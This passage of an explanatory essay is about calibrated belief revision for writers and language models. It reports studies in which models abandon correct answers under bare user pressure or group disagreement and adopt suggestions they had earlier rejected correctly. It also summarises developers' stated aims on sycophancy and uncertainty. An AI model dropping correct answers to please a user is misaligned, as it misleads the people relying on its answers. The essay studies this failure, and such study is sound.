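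An argument gives the writer more to evaluate than a verdict does. If a critic says only that a date is wrong, the writer can judge the claim only by the critic's reliability. If the critic says that the council minutes give a different date, the writer can look them up. On the equal-weight view, the writer should first consider the argument, then give weight to any disagreement that remains after each side has heard the other's reasons. On Kelly's view, the argument should move the writer as far as its quality warrants, whoever made it. Both views allow a decisive argument from an unreliable critic to settle the matter. A failed argument should also weaken the verdict that rested on it, so if the minutes don't contain the date, the writer should trust the verdict less than the critic's good record alone would warrant.

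### Telling reasons from pressure

Models often fail to distinguish unsupported pushback from evidence. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested four open models with three to eight billion parameters on four datasets. When a model answered correctly, a user suggested a wrong answer and asked, "Are you sure?" When it answered incorrectly, it received a note with evidence for the right answer.

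| Model | Right answers abandoned under pressure | Wrong answers corrected with evidence | Corrected when the user claimed the same evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

The two Llama models yielded to a bare suggestion more often than they learned from evidence. On a fact-checking dataset, training Llama 3.1 to resist pressure lowered its rate of yielding by 32.9 percentage points, but it also lowered its rate of correcting errors with evidence by 48.9 to 53.7 points, depending on who supplied the evidence. Training models both to resist pressure and to accept evidence worked better, though the two abilities did not both improve in 7 of 16 combinations of model and dataset.

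Instructions have a similar drawback. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) told 23 open models that four others unanimously disagreed with their answer. On MMLU, the exam questions used in several earlier experiments, the models switched to the group's wrong answer on 22.8% of the questions they had got right alone. Adding a one-line reason for the wrong answer raised this rate only to 24.9%, and making the group sound certain lowered it to 18.6%.

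An instruction to reflect before answering helped the models keep 7.9 percentage points more of their right answers when the group was wrong. It also made them accept 15.3 points fewer corrections when the group was right. At those rates, the instruction improves accuracy only if the draft is right in at least 66% of disagreements. In the worked example the draft is right in 63%, so the instruction would slightly reduce accuracy.

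Hussain and Nielbo also wrote a prompt close to Kelly's advice, in which they told the model to decide on the merits and to abandon its answer only for a reason it could name. The prompt raised resistance by 4.9 points but lowered willingness to accept corrections by 10.7 points. The group had offered no reasons to judge, so the prompt could make the models more reluctant to change their answers but not more selective about when to do so.

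### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, bears on both hedging and deference. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists the rules of an earlier version, which include "Don't be sycophantic" and "Express uncertainty". A user can override the sycophancy rule by asking, because it is a user-level rule, but context alone can override the uncertainty rule, which is only a guideline. A request to make a paragraph more compelling might therefore override the uncertainty rule, even if the user never asked for more certainty.

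The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode* quotes OpenAI's aim that a model should act like a "firm sounding board" and not hand out praise. That guidance is mainly about flattery, and a model that doesn't flatter a user can still give in to a mistaken correction. OpenAI sometimes revises the Model Spec, so the current wording and ranking of these rules may differ.

In its constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic says it wants Claude to acknowledge uncertainty where it matters and to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. This rules out unfounded qualifications as well as overstated certainty. Anthropic also accepts that calibrated views, based on evidence and sound reasoning, may conflict with the positions of official scientific or government bodies, so a source's standing alone doesn't settle a question. However, these aims don't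 specify how far a model should change its position when a particular critic objects.

### Changing, doubting or checking

A writer can respond to an objection by changing the answer, keeping it with lower confidence or looking for evidence. Changing the answer is right when the replacement is more likely to be true, as when the critic cites a source that settles the matter, or when a reliable, independent critic contradicts an answer the writer was unsure of. The writer then needs to decide how confident to be in the replacement. If a model that is 60% sure switches to the answer of an adviser who is right 80% of the time, its confidence in the new answer should be 73%. This is lower than the adviser's record because the model's original view is still evidence against the new answer.

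When an objection is credible but too weak to reverse the answer, the model should keep the answer but express less confidence in it, for example 63% instead of 80%. It might change "almost certainly" to "probably", but only for the disputed claim. If the objection leaves both the original answer and its replacement more likely wrong than right, the model should answer "I don't know".

Looking for evidence is best when a check is practical and could change the decision. After the contradiction in the worked example, the model would be right 63% of the time. An independent check that is right 95% of the time would raise this to 95%. A model that is 98% sure and contradicted by a 60% adviser should still be 97% sure. Even if the same check then contradicted it, its answer would still have a 63% chance of being right. The check wouldn't change the answer, so it would be worth running only if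 the reader needed an accurate confidence figure.

A model can check a critic's claim by working out the answer itself. When Hussain and Nielbo told models to reason step by step before answering exam questions in subjects such as mathematics and physics, the models kept 7.2 percentage points more of their right answers and accepted 9.6 points more corrections. On subjects that depend on recall, neither figure changed significantly. Graduate-level science questions can also be worked out, but the models got only 37% of them right. On those questions, reasoning led the models to keep more right answers but accept fewer corrections, as the other instructions had. Hussain and Nielbo expect retrieval or a software tool to help where reasoning fails, but they didn't test this.

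A check also has to affect the answer. Kawada and Kellis asked models to judge suggested solutions to logic problems, then gave them the same suggestions while they solved the problems. The models adopted 93% to 100% of the suggestions they had correctly rejected earlier. A loop that relies on a model to act on its own verdict can therefore fail even when the verdict is right. When a program can test the answer, as with code or logical constraints, it is safer to have the program block any revision that fails.
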